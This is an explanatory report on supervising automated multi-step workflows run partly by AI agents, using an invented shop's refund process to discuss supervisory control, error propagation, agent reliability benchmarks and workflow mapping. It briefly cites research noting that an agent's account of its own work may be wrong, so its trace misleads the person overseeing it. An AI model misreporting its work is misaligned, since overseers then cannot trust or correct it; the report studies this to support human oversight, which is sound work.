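# Systems thinking as a skill for supervising automated multi-step workflows

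## What supervising an automated workflow involves

An automated workflow is a sequence or network of steps that machines carry out, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Payroll runs and insurance claims have worked this way for decades. Many of the steps are now carried out by AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and take a series of actions towards a goal. Previously, a programmer had to write out each action in advance. A human supervisor usually remains responsible for the result, and has to notice, stop and correct errors made by other people or machines.

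A workflow can give a wrong result even when every step looks right. To find such an error, a supervisor has to know how the steps depend on one another. Engineers and management writers call reasoning about this dependence systems thinking. It is not settled whether people can learn it well enough to supervise better, or whether a shop or a hospital would do more good by rebuilding the workflow.

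### A refund workflow

An invented online shop will serve as the example from here on. It handles refund requests in five steps:

1. Read the customer's message and extract the order number, the complaint and the price.
2. Find the order in the shop's database.
3. Decide whether the customer is eligible for a refund.
4. Calculate the refund.
5. Pay it and record the payment.

Once a week a separate job goes through past refunds and updates the eligibility rule that step three applies.

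A hand-off is a point where one step passes data, instructions or control to another. The main line of the refund workflow has four hand-offs, and the price that step one extracts passes through three of them before step four uses it. The weekly job works through shared state, meaning data that several steps read or change, rather than through a direct hand-off. Step five writes to the refund record, the job reads that record and rewrites the rule, and step three reads the rule. This week's refunds therefore affect next week's decisions, which produce next week's refunds. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output later changes its input.

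The shop's supervisor can open the trace, a step-by-step record of what the workflow did. The shop has also set up one checkpoint, a place where a person or program must check the work before it continues. Here, any refund above 500 euros needs the supervisor's approval. Smaller refunds go out without human review.

### From doing the task to supervising it

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent much of his career studying this kind of work, which he called supervisory control. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) defines it as a situation in which a person interprets events with a computer's help and sets subgoals, which the computer then pursues automatically. The name comes from an analogy with a boss and staff, which *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan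 and Hennessy, 1984) explains. The boss gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize for the boss what happened.

Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish a strict sense of "supervisory control" from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer acts on its surroundings, senses the effects and adjusts, with only general authorisation from a person. In the broad sense, it may do no more than condense data for a display, or expand a command into detailed actions without checking their effect. A supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, because everything he or she sees and does passes through the computer. In a refund workflow, for example, step five might confirm that the bank accepted the payment or merely send the instruction, and the screen could show "paid" in both cases.

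The move away from hands-on work was gradual. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history that starts in 1940, lists six stages on the way to remotely supervised robots. The operator first controls the physical task directly, and in the second stage works through displays and controls. In the third, a computer between the operator and the task carries out commands. In the fourth, the computer also answers questions and runs the task alone for short periods. In the fifth, its work is divided between one machine that deals with the person and another that deals with the task, perhaps far away. In the sixth, one person supervises several such processes. Sheridan was writing about robots, but a refund clerk's job could change in the same way, from opening letters and counting out money to overseeing a few hundred cases a day without handling any of them.

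Sheridan and Hennessy describe the person's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. The small adjustments happen at very short intervals, an intervention leads to new instructions somewhat later, and learning changes the planning only over long periods. In the shop, planning means deciding what counts as a valid claim, and learning might mean noticing in March that the rule from January was too generous.

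Two other versions of the list each add an item: Sheridan adds discovering when the machine has failed or finished, and Sheridan's *Automation*, a short statement on the field, adds diagnosing problems. These items deserve their own lines because a supervisor cannot diagnose or repair a failure that nobody has found, and some errors are silent, meaning they set off no alarm and fail no check.

The supervisor also can't make up for this by watching everything. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a complex system that acts partly on its own produces more events than one person can follow, and that even someone with access to all the information may be unable to weigh it. They add that each level of a layered system hides much of what the others are doing, which is efficient in normal operation but a serious obstacle when conditions are abnormal. How far a supervisor relies on the system also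 depends on how trustworthy it seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. A supervisor who trusts it too little ends up redoing its work, and at some point would be quicker without it.

All this is more a vocabulary than a theory. The nine experts at the two-day workshop that led to Sheridan and Hennessy's volume concluded that no single model of supervisory control was yet appropriate. Sheridan later compared the search for one to the search for a single model of "management". The lists are useful for asking which parts of the job a workflow leaves to a person, but they don't indicate how well the person will do them.

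### The practice that automation removes

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the best-known reason to expect trouble when people supervise automation. Bainbridge argued that automation leaves an operator to monitor whether the system is working and, if it isn't, to take over or call someone more experienced. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, with little thought for whether the remaining tasks make a job that a person can do.

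Bainbridge argues that an operator who takes over from automation needs manual skill, knowledge of the process, and a current picture of what the process is doing. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has only watched for a long time may now be a beginner. Knowledge of the process lets the operator work out a new strategy for an unusual situation. People retrieve knowledge readily only if they use it often, and in Bainbridge's view this type of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. Classroom theory without practical exercises is not enough, because learners have no framework in which the theory means anything. Operators of manual plants used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up a picture of the process, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

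Monitoring is also difficult. The computer is used because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check its decisions one by one as it makes them. The person monitoring it can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. If the designers chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, it is unclear how far a person's judgement of them can be trusted.

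The first people to supervise a newly automated process often did the work by hand before, and the system relies partly on skills that their successors will never have had the chance to acquire. The shop's present supervisor paid refunds by hand for years and would probably sense that something was off about a refund larger than the purchase, but a successor who has only approved refunds on a screen might not. The most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may therefore need the greatest investment in training that person.

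Bainbridge's 1983 paper about chemical plants and cockpits applies less to refunds than people who cite it sometimes assume. It is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and it gives no figure for how fast knowledge decays. The part about manual control has little bearing on office work. Refunds also involve less time pressure than flying an aircraft, because a refund can wait until tomorrow. Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and recommended automatic shut-down wherever stopping is simple and cheap. The part about knowledge applies best, because a supervisor who never calculates a refund gets no feedback on whether his or her idea of the calculation is right.

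Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and claim that extended use erodes the abilities needed to oversee them. It is a position paper, and they describe some of the evidence as early. Their account of how the job has changed since Bainbridge wrote is more persuasive. The person overseeing an agent is often also its user, with their own task to finish. The agent produces plans, tool choices and messages faster than anyone can read them. Its account of its own work may also be wrong, so a trace can mislead the person who relies on it. When several agents work together, a failure can arise because one does not pass on information or ask for information it needs, and close attention to a single agent's reasoning will not reliably reveal this.

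### Fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, "error" can mean a mistake in the code, a wrong number on a screen or a customer with the wrong amount of money. Supervisors have to distinguish these because they occur at different times and call for different responses. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines computer engineers' standard terms for them. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

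Suppose a programmer enters a tax rate of 2% instead of 20% in step four of the refund workflow. This mistake is a fault, which stays dormant while the shop handles only tax-free goods. It becomes active with the first taxed order, when step four calculates the wrong amount. That amount, stored in the workflow's memory, is an error. The failure occurs when step five pays it, so someone can still step in after the error and before the payment.

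Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure. If step two records the wrong colour for a returned jacket and no later step uses the colour, the customer still gets the correct refund. An error becomes dangerous through propagation, when later steps reuse the wrong result.

The 2% slip produces an error inside a step. Step four breaks its own specification, the statement of what it must do, and anyone who tests the step with a taxed price will see that. But Avižienis and colleagues recognize that a system can also meet its specification and still fail, because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. This matters a great deal for a workflow, because each step may have a sensible specification of its own while nobody has written down what the steps must agree on.

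### How two correct steps overpay a customer

A customer returns a jacket that cost 100 euros plus 20% tax. The customer's message includes the 120 euros on the receipt, so step one passes on a price of 120. Step four is designed for prices without tax, so it adds 20% and gets 144 euros. Step five refunds that amount, which is 24 euros more than the customer paid.

| | Input | Required result | Actual result |
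|---|---|---|---|
| Test of step one | Message that mentions 120 euros paid | 120 | 120 |
| Test of step four | Price of 100 euros without tax | 120 | 120 |
| Whole workflow | Message that mentions 120 euros paid | 120 | 144 |

Both steps pass their own tests, and the tests are reasonable. This is an interaction error, which comes from how steps fit together even though each meets its own specification. Better components would not prevent it. Even if step one read every message perfectly and step four never made an arithmetic mistake, the shop would still overpay by a fifth on every order taxed at this rate.

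Safety engineers know that a physical machine can fail even when each component works according to its specification. In one such case, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a directive about an aircraft whose stall warning could come late if the stall began while the flaps were moving.

In the refund case, one engineer may blame step one for passing on a price that includes tax, and another may blame step four for treating that price as untaxed. A third may blame the hand-off, where the number is labelled "price" with no indication of whether tax is included. A fault is a judged cause, so the definition does not settle which of them is right. Changing either step alone would correct the error, but changing both would not. If one team makes step one remove the tax while another stops step four from adding it, the customer receives 100 euros, which is 20 too few, even though both steps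 again work as their teams intended.

The error is also silent, because no program crashes, 144 euros is far below the 500-euro checkpoint, and a customer who gets too much money back has little reason to report it. Meanwhile, it propagates. Step five records the 144-euro refund, and the weekly job uses that figure along with all the others when it revises the eligibility rule on the weekend. An instructor could introduce the mismatch deliberately to test whether a supervisor can catch it. It would then be a planted fault, a known fault that someone puts into a workflow to train or test its supervisors.

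### Systems thinking

Donella Meadows's *Thinking in Systems*, published in 2008 after her death, is the most widely read introduction to the subject. Meadows defines a system as a set of things whose interconnections make them produce their own pattern of behaviour over time. She argues that this behaviour comes more from the system's structure, above all its feedback loops and the stocks that build up or drain away within it, than from outside events. On this view, a manager who sees refund costs rise should look at how the workflow fits together before blaming an unusual batch of customers. That is good advice for the tax error, though outside events sometimes matter too, such as a government changing the tax rate.

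In a 2015 paper, the systems engineers Ross Arnold and Jon Wade defined systems thinking more practically as a set of analytic skills for identifying and understanding systems, predicting their behaviour and devising changes that produce a desired effect. Calling it a set of skills implies that people can practise it and be tested on it.

Not everyone uses the term that way. Writers have called systems thinking a science, a method, an approach, a discipline and a conceptual framework, and critics have complained that authors simply assume their own definition. Some of the confusion arises because the name covers both systemic thinking, which means understanding the whole without taking it apart, and systematic thinking, which means going through a problem step by step. A supervisor who uses a checklist to confirm that each of the five refund steps did its job is being systematic, but will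 still approve the 144 euros.

The broad definitions are also hard to use in training supervisors. If systems thinking is a general way of seeing the world in terms of wholes and relationships, it is hard to say what would count as doing it badly. To avoid this problem, the rest of this report uses the term more narrowly, to mean predicting and explaining a workflow's behaviour from the links between its steps. This still includes feedback, delay and accumulation, because links produce them. It excludes general open-mindedness and a taste for the big picture, which may be admirable but can't easily be marked right or wrong in a test.

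A supervisor's predictions can be checked for accuracy. Suppose a programmer changes step one on a Wednesday so that it passes on prices without tax, and leaves step four unchanged. A supervisor skilled in systems thinking should be able to predict that the next jacket refund will be 120 euros, and that the coming weekend's update of the eligibility rule will still use every 144-euro refund from before the change.

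## Estimating how errors spread from step to step

A supervisor deciding how much to check needs a rough idea of how often a whole run goes wrong. The usual estimate multiplies together the probabilities that each step is right. If each step is right with probability p, and one step's success doesn't affect the next one's chances, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. Suppose each of the five refund steps is right 98% of the time. Then 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, of runs finish without an error, and the other 9.6% contain at least one. At 300 requests a day, that is about 29 refunds with errors.

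The formula also gives the accuracy each step needs to meet a target. To cut the share of faulty runs to 1%, the shop would need each step to be right 99.8% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to calculate that a model can carry out ln s / ln p steps before its chance of a clean run falls to s. That chance falls to one half after about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, about 69 at 99%, and about 690 at 99.9%. A gain of one percentage point, which hardly shows in a test of single steps, can therefore double the length of the workflow a model can handle.

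The estimate assumes that steps fail independently and at a constant rate, that errors are never corrected later, and that all errors arise inside steps. Few real workflows meet all these conditions, and some departures from them make the estimate too high while others make it too low.

### Shared causes

Steps often fail together because the same thing makes several of them hard. Suppose one customer in ten writes so confusingly that each of five steps errs on 20% of those messages, while no step ever errs on the rest. Each step's overall error rate is still 2%, but the errors are concentrated in the same runs, so only 6.7% of runs contain any.

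The share of runs with an error in at least one step cannot exceed the sum of the steps' error rates, which is 10% here, even if the errors are correlated. Assuming independence therefore gives close to the worst case for a short chain of reliable steps. If a supervisor audits a large number of finished refunds and finds 15% of them wrong, the steps' tested error rates can't explain the result. Either the steps make more errors in service than they did in tests, or something goes wrong at the hand-offs.

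Assuming that errors are independent is more dangerous when a supervisor relies on one model to check another. Suppose the shop has two models read every message and stops the run if they disagree. If each misreads 2% of messages independently, both misread only 0.04%. If the misreadings all come from the same confusing tenth of messages but are otherwise independent, both misread 0.4%, ten times as many. Any message they misread in the same way goes through because the models agree.

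Models from different companies share some failures. *3DCodeEdit* (2026) tested two leading models on editing programs that describe 3D objects. On one group of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 52.5% of the time and GPT-6.1-sol 57.6%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on about 20% of the tasks, but both failed on about 26%. The overlap is modest, and these tasks are much harder than reading a refund request, but it still isn't safe to assume that a checker from another company will fail independently.

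### Errors that later steps repair, hide or enlarge

The formula counts runs in which some step goes wrong, but many of those errors never cause a failure. For example, step two may find the right order from the customer's name even though step one garbled the order number. When later steps recover like this, the formula overestimates how often customers will notice a problem.

Other steps only hide an error. If step one can't find a price and step four fills in the average price for that product, the workflow finishes normally without reporting the missing price, which would otherwise have stopped it.

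A step added to find and correct errors also makes mistakes. Suppose a checker repairs 80% of wrong refunds and spoils 5% of right ones. If 9.6% of refunds were wrong, the checker lowers that to 6.4%. If only 2% were wrong, it raises that to 5.3%. The fewer errors a workflow makes, the lower the rate of false corrections must be for the checker to help.

*What to Format and How* (2026), a study of models that format documents, reports that results stayed flat or got slightly worse when models re-examined their own output, because they mistook correct formatting for violations and tried to fix it. Rerunning failed tool calls improved results modestly for some models and not at all for others.

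Self-checking worked better in *When Tools Lie* (2026), where AI agents solved mathematical problems with at most one falsified tool result per run. Over 496 trials on 31 problems, the false results did the most damage to agents with no verification, and requiring agents to reflect substantially reduced the damage. The two findings are compatible because a model can redo a calculation, whereas the formatting study attributes its result to models' lack of the specialized knowledge to judge their own work. In the shop, a model could probably recheck a refund amount but might do no better the second time at deciding whether a scratch counts as damage.

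An early error can also do more harm as later steps use it. Given a wrong order number, step two may retrieve another customer's order, and then the eligibility decision, the amount and the recipient may all be wrong. The formula counts this as one faulty run, the same as a refund that is a cent too low.

Language models may also make new mistakes because they read their own earlier output. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked the model to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

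The researchers then inserted a chosen share of wrong totals into the history that the models saw. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers scored only whether the model had made the latest addition correctly, so inherited errors did not count against it. Making the models larger did not help, but models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected. Since many current agents use such models, this effect is probably weaker now than in 2025.

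A wrong value can persist even if it causes no new mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes a long, easy task in which a model had to keep count. Once the count in its own history was wrong, the model continued from that value. Serval observed no counting errors when an exact statement of the correct count preceded each message, but stating it only once did not reliably keep the count correct. The experimenter supplied the correct count, whereas a shop would need its own trustworthy source for each value.

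The formula leaves out interaction errors. In the tax example, each step's own error rate is zero, so the formula predicts no faulty runs. A supervisor could include an error rate for each hand-off in the product, but would have to estimate it from complete runs because tests of single steps do not measure it.

### The half-life of an AI agent

An agent chooses its own actions, so there is often no fixed list of steps to multiply. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed counting minutes instead. The data came from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on tasks of different lengths and measures the length of each task by how long a human needs for it. Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every such minute, which statisticians call a constant hazard. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

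0.5^(t/h)

where h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. By analogy with radioactive decay, h is the agent's half-life. The model follows from the compounding formula if a long task is a chain of equally risky subtasks, any of which can ruin the whole.

Under the half-life model, an agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long, which is less than a minute. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The half-life model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, a fair match given how noisy the data are.

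Ord left open whether the pattern would hold beyond these tasks, which were mostly software and research engineering, with automatic scoring and no other agents. People's success rate fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts, perhaps because they are better at recovering from their mistakes.

The constant hazard did not last long as the leading hypothesis. In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k that lets the hazard change over time:

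0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so that an agent that has survived so far becomes less likely to fail in the next minute. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result within weeks and wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. For an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, the two formulas give quite different answers for shorter and longer ones:

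| Length of task | Success with constant hazard | Success with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |

The choice of curve matters most at the high reliability a business would want. Ord points out that the Weibull curve makes the task length for 99% success one-twentieth of what METR's own curve gives. The two curves fit the data about equally well, so we can't determine the correct length from the data.

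A falling curve also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent gets safer as it works. Suppose half of all jobs are easy, with a 90% chance of surviving each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent then succeeds on 50% of one-hour jobs. It succeeds on 81% of easy two-hour jobs and 1% of hard ones, for an average of 41%, well above the 25% that a constant hazard would give. The risk seems to drop sharply in the second hour, although it stays the same for each kind of job.

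Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this ambiguity applies to such curves in general. A curve like METR's can come from tasks whose hazard falls, stays level or rises, as long as the tasks differ enough from one another. Tasks seem to differ a good deal. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs by one agent on one task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, when about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent.

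Zhao uses these repeated runs to test whether the hazard changes during a task. If it is constant within each task, two runs of a task should both succeed about as often as a single run of a task twice as long. If the hazard rises during a task, both runs should succeed more often than the single longer run, and if it falls, less often. In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear signs of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the hazard appeared to rise for the five strongest models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When the analysis included only tasks on which people had been timed, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

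This removes much of the reason for replacing the half-life model with a falling hazard, though it does not show that the half-life model is correct. Zhao's test assumes that long tasks are not inherently harder per minute than short ones, and the data never include the same task at two lengths. An apparent rise in the hazard could therefore simply mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time. The half-life is still a useful rule for tasks fairly close to the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, but it is a poor guide to 99% reliability. A supervisor has no good reason to stop watching an agent because its first hour went well. Supervisors have to read the traces of failed runs to find out where in a run a fault entered.

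### When results return as inputs

The compounding formula and the half-life describe a single run, so they don't cover the feedback loop through the weekly job, where this week's wrong decisions become precedents for next week's eligibility rule.

Let f be the share of wrong decisions among the precedents that the job uses. Suppose the new rule passes on a fraction a of that share to the next week's decisions, and fresh mistakes in the steps add one percentage point. Then

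f(next week) = a × f + 0.01

If a is 0.9, 10% of old errors drop out each week, and the share stops growing when they equal the new errors coming in. Then 0.1 × f = 0.01, so f is 10%. A test of the steps would find only the 1% rate of new errors, a tenth of that share. In general, the share settles at 0.01/(1 − a), so it is very sensitive to a when a is close to 1. It settles at 2% when a is 0.5 and at 20% when a is 0.95.

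If a is exactly 1, no old errors drop out and the share rises by a point a week. Above 1, each wrong precedent leads to more than one new wrong decision. That could happen if the job generalizes from one bad excuse that step three accepted to a whole class of similar excuses, or if customers tell their friends which excuse works. The share then grows faster and faster until it saturates, because there are hardly any correct decisions left to spoil. The simple equation stops being realistic some time before that, since it would eventually take the share past 100%. Starting from a clean record, it gives these figures:

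| Week | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 10.0% | 15.9% |
| 20 | 8.8% | 20.0% | 57.3% |
| 30 | 9.6% | 30.0% | saturated |

In week four, a shop whose error rate will level off at 10% looks almost the same as one where nearly every decision will be wrong by the summer. A supervisor who audits 100 refunds that week would expect to find three or four errors in one shop and four or five in the other, a difference smaller than normal chance variation.

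Delay makes this worse. If the supervisor learns of wrong refunds from accounts that run four weeks late, then in week ten of the runaway case the accounts show 7.7% when the true figure is already 15.9%. The early weeks may also not look alarming, because each is only slightly worse than the last and the supervisor's idea of normal may shift gradually too.

Delay also hides the effect of a repair. Suppose the supervisor of the shop whose error rate settled at 10% finds the source of the fresh mistakes and removes it completely. The old precedents remain, so 6.6% of decisions are still wrong four weeks later. A supervisor who expected an immediate result may decide that the repair failed and change something else. Players of the beer game, a simulated supply chain, make a similar mistake when they order more stock because they forget what is already on its way. If a is above 1, the wrong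 precedents keep multiplying even after the source is removed, until someone takes them out of the record.

These values of a are invented, and a real shop would have to measure its own. It could run the weekly job on two copies of the refund record, one with an extra percentage point of wrong refunds, and compare the resulting decisions. If the extra point of errors in the record adds 0.9 of a point of errors to the decisions, a is 0.9.

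### DELEGATE-52, a test over twenty edits

Experiments on long chains show how far real losses depart from a constant rate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) reports the largest experiment discussed here. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting ledgers, recipes, music notation and computer code.

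Every edit in the benchmark can be undone, so nobody had to write reference answers. For example, the model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then in the next interaction merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. Laban and colleagues chained ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, and started a fresh session for each interaction, so that the model had only the current documents and the new instruction. After each round trip, a domain-specific program compared the result with the original and scored it out of 100. The program ignored harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g, but lowered the score for a change from 200 g to 800 g.

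All 19 models damaged the documents. The average loss after 20 interactions was about 50%, and about 25% even for the three best models. Python code was the main exception, since 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, kept a score of at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 domains.

If every round trip lost the same fraction of what remained, the score after the first one would be enough to predict the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 after two interactions, and 0.968¹⁰ gives about 72 after twenty. The measured score was 80.9. The prediction is too low for other models as well:

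| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Prediction for 20 | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |

One likely reason is that the average combines sturdy and fragile documents, as with the easy and hard jobs above, and the fragile ones have less left to lose once most of their content is gone. Most documents also had fewer than ten possible edits, so later round trips repeated earlier ones. The loss continued at a slower rate, and GPT 5.4 ended at 58.7 when the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions.

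Short trials can hide large differences between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 started level, but after twenty interactions Kimi was almost 16 points ahead. A shop that tested them on only one round trip would have had no reason to prefer Kimi. Short trials can also understate the effect of working conditions. Removing irrelevant documents from the model's input improved GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 after twenty.

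Most of the damage came in sudden drops, not the gradual decline that the averages suggest. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a loss of at least ten points in a single round trip, and such failures made up more than 80% of each model's total loss. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of the chains contained at least one within 20 interactions, so a supervisor who opens two or three documents may find nothing wrong and conclude that the rest are fine. The stronger models' errors are also harder to spot. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest mostly altered it, which a quick look at a document's length would not reveal.

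It is less clear how far the results apply to real work. No human supervisor reviewed the work between edits, and in most tests the models had no tools. When the researchers added basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, the four models they tried did slightly worse, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. Better software around the model might change that. In *DocOps* (2026), another benchmark of document work, GPT-5.5 passed between 13.8% and 67.1% of tasks depending on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions.

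Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test and adds that commercial systems can reduce such losses with verification and specialized tools. That is plausible, but the post gives no measurements of the reduction.

The method doesn't show which half of a round trip caused a loss, and it excludes edits that can't be undone, such as writing a summary. It may also make the models look slightly better than they are. In about one-sixth of the edits that Laban and colleagues examined, the model had carried out only part of the instruction, which probably made the edit easier to reverse.

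The 25% figure is dated, because the newest models in the study came out in early 2026. On 3DCodeEdit, the average pass rate rose from 34.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September. Current models would probably do better on DELEGATE-52 too, though the 3DCodeEdit gain doesn't show by how much. DELEGATE-52 is public, so a supervisor who wants a figure for a newer model can run it, preferably for the full 20 interactions.

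## Mapping a workflow and placing checks before it runs

To decide where to put checks, a supervisor needs a map of the workflow, a written account of how its steps depend on one another. Knowing that about 9.6% of runs contain an error isn't enough. The best time to make the map is before the workflow runs, when checks are easy to move and no customer has received the wrong amount.

### What the map has to cover

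A supervisor needs to know six things about the whole workflow. For the refund workflow, they are:

1. Which step uses whose results. Step four uses the price from step one, although two other steps run in between.
2. What each hand-off assumes. Step four assumes that the price excludes tax.
3. What state the steps share. Here it is the refund record and the eligibility rule.
4. Where feedback and delay lie. The weekly job turns this week's decisions into next week's rule, and the accounts may arrive weeks late.
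5. Which effects nobody can undo. Once money reaches a customer's account, the shop can only ask for it back.
6. What lies outside the map. The bank, the customers and the company that supplies the language model can all change the result.

The state that agents share includes plans, notes and beliefs about what they have seen, as well as files and databases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that in 71 of them the error first affected these plans, notes or beliefs. Two errors began in the agents' environment, such as a file or an outside service. A language model did the labelling and no person repeated it, so the counts are rough, but a map that lists only the databases would probably miss most of what goes wrong.

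Effects that nobody can undo need special care. Software engineers often recover from a crash by restoring a saved copy of the program's state, but this doesn't reverse a payment, and Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent may make the same payment again. Conventional software attaches a key to each request so that the receiver can ignore duplicates. An agent writes its request anew each time, so a key derived from the first request may not match the second. The shop could avoid this by deriving the key from the order and item numbers.

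A supervisor can't list everything outside a workflow map, but can at least write down which outside services the workflow calls and what it does when one rejects a request. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one system and found that 26 broke off when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of those, the software around the agents then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A map of the agents alone would show neither the filter nor the software that issued the answer.

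### Mental models and situation awareness

Psychologists call a person's internal picture of how something works a mental model. In 1984, David Kieras and Susan Bovair published experiments in which people learned to operate a small control panel with switches, buttons and lights. Those who first learned how the device worked picked up the procedures faster, remembered them better and found shortcuts far more often than those who learned the steps by rote. A further experiment showed that knowing how the components were connected helped, but general principles and descriptions of single components did not. This suggests that a map of a workflow's connections would help a supervisor more than a lecture on how language models work, although a panel of switches is much simpler than a workflow with agents in it.

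Besides the lasting knowledge in a mental model, a supervisor needs the current picture of the process that Bainbridge described. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, called this situation awareness and in 1995 divided it into three levels. At the first level a person perceives the relevant facts, at the second understands what they mean together, and at the third predicts what will happen next. In the jacket example, a supervisor at the first level sees a refund of 144 euros and a receipt for 120. At the second, the supervisor realises that the shop is about to pay back more than it received. At the third, the supervisor predicts that the weekend's update of the eligibility rule will use the wrong figure.

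A screen can show the facts, but understanding them and predicting what will happen next depend on the supervisor's mental model of the workflow. Noticing the facts also depends partly on that model, because the supervisor has to know that the receipt is worth opening.

Endsley's levels of situation awareness work better as a checklist than as an explanation. John Flach warned in 1995 that the term invites circular reasoning, in which investigators blame an operator's mistake on a loss of situation awareness, then cite the mistake as evidence of the loss.

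### A dependency graph

The simplest map is a dependency graph, a diagram with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to every step that uses its results. The same information fits in a table with one row per arrow. These are some of the rows for the refund workflow:

| Result | From | To | What the sender provides | What the receiver assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | Step one | Step two | The number the customer typed | A number in the database |
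| Price | Step one | Step four | The amount on the receipt, with tax | A price without tax |
| Refund amount | Step four | Step five | The calculated refund | An amount the shop owes |
| Refund record | Step five | Weekly job | Every refund paid | Refunds that were correct |
| Eligibility rule | Weekly job | Step three | A rule based on past refunds | The shop's actual policy |

Many workflow diagrams show only the order in which steps run. Someone who compares only neighbouring steps in such a diagram would never check step one's price against step four's assumption. A dependency graph connects the two directly with an arrow.

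A reader can see the tax error in the last two columns, though not from the arrow alone, as long as the entries are specific. If both entries were "price in euros", the mismatch would not be visible. It helps if the people who built each step fill in their own column separately and someone else compares the entries.

The graph also shows how far an error can spread. Anything reached by following the arrows from a faulty step may be wrong, so an error in step one may affect the whole workflow. A path that returns to its starting point, such as the one through the weekly job, is a feedback loop. The same graph can later help someone review a finished run.

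### A causal loop diagram

A dependency graph shows that a loop exists but not whether it makes errors grow or shrink. A causal loop diagram can show this. Its points are quantities, and each arrow has a sign. A plus means that more of one quantity leads to more of the next, and a minus means that more leads to less. A loop with an even number of minus signs, including none, is reinforcing, so it amplifies a change. A loop with an odd number is balancing, so it counteracts the change.

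In the shop, more wrong refunds in the record make the eligibility rule more lenient. A more lenient rule leads to more wrong approvals, which add more wrong refunds to the record. All three arrows have a plus sign, so the loop is reinforcing. A second loop runs through the supervisor. More wrong approvals raise the refund costs in the accounts, higher costs lead to stricter audits, and stricter audits reduce wrong approvals. This loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing.

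The person drawing the diagram also marks delays, usually with two short strokes across the arrow. If the accounts run four weeks late, the supervisor may keep tightening the audits after the problem is gone and start rejecting valid claims.

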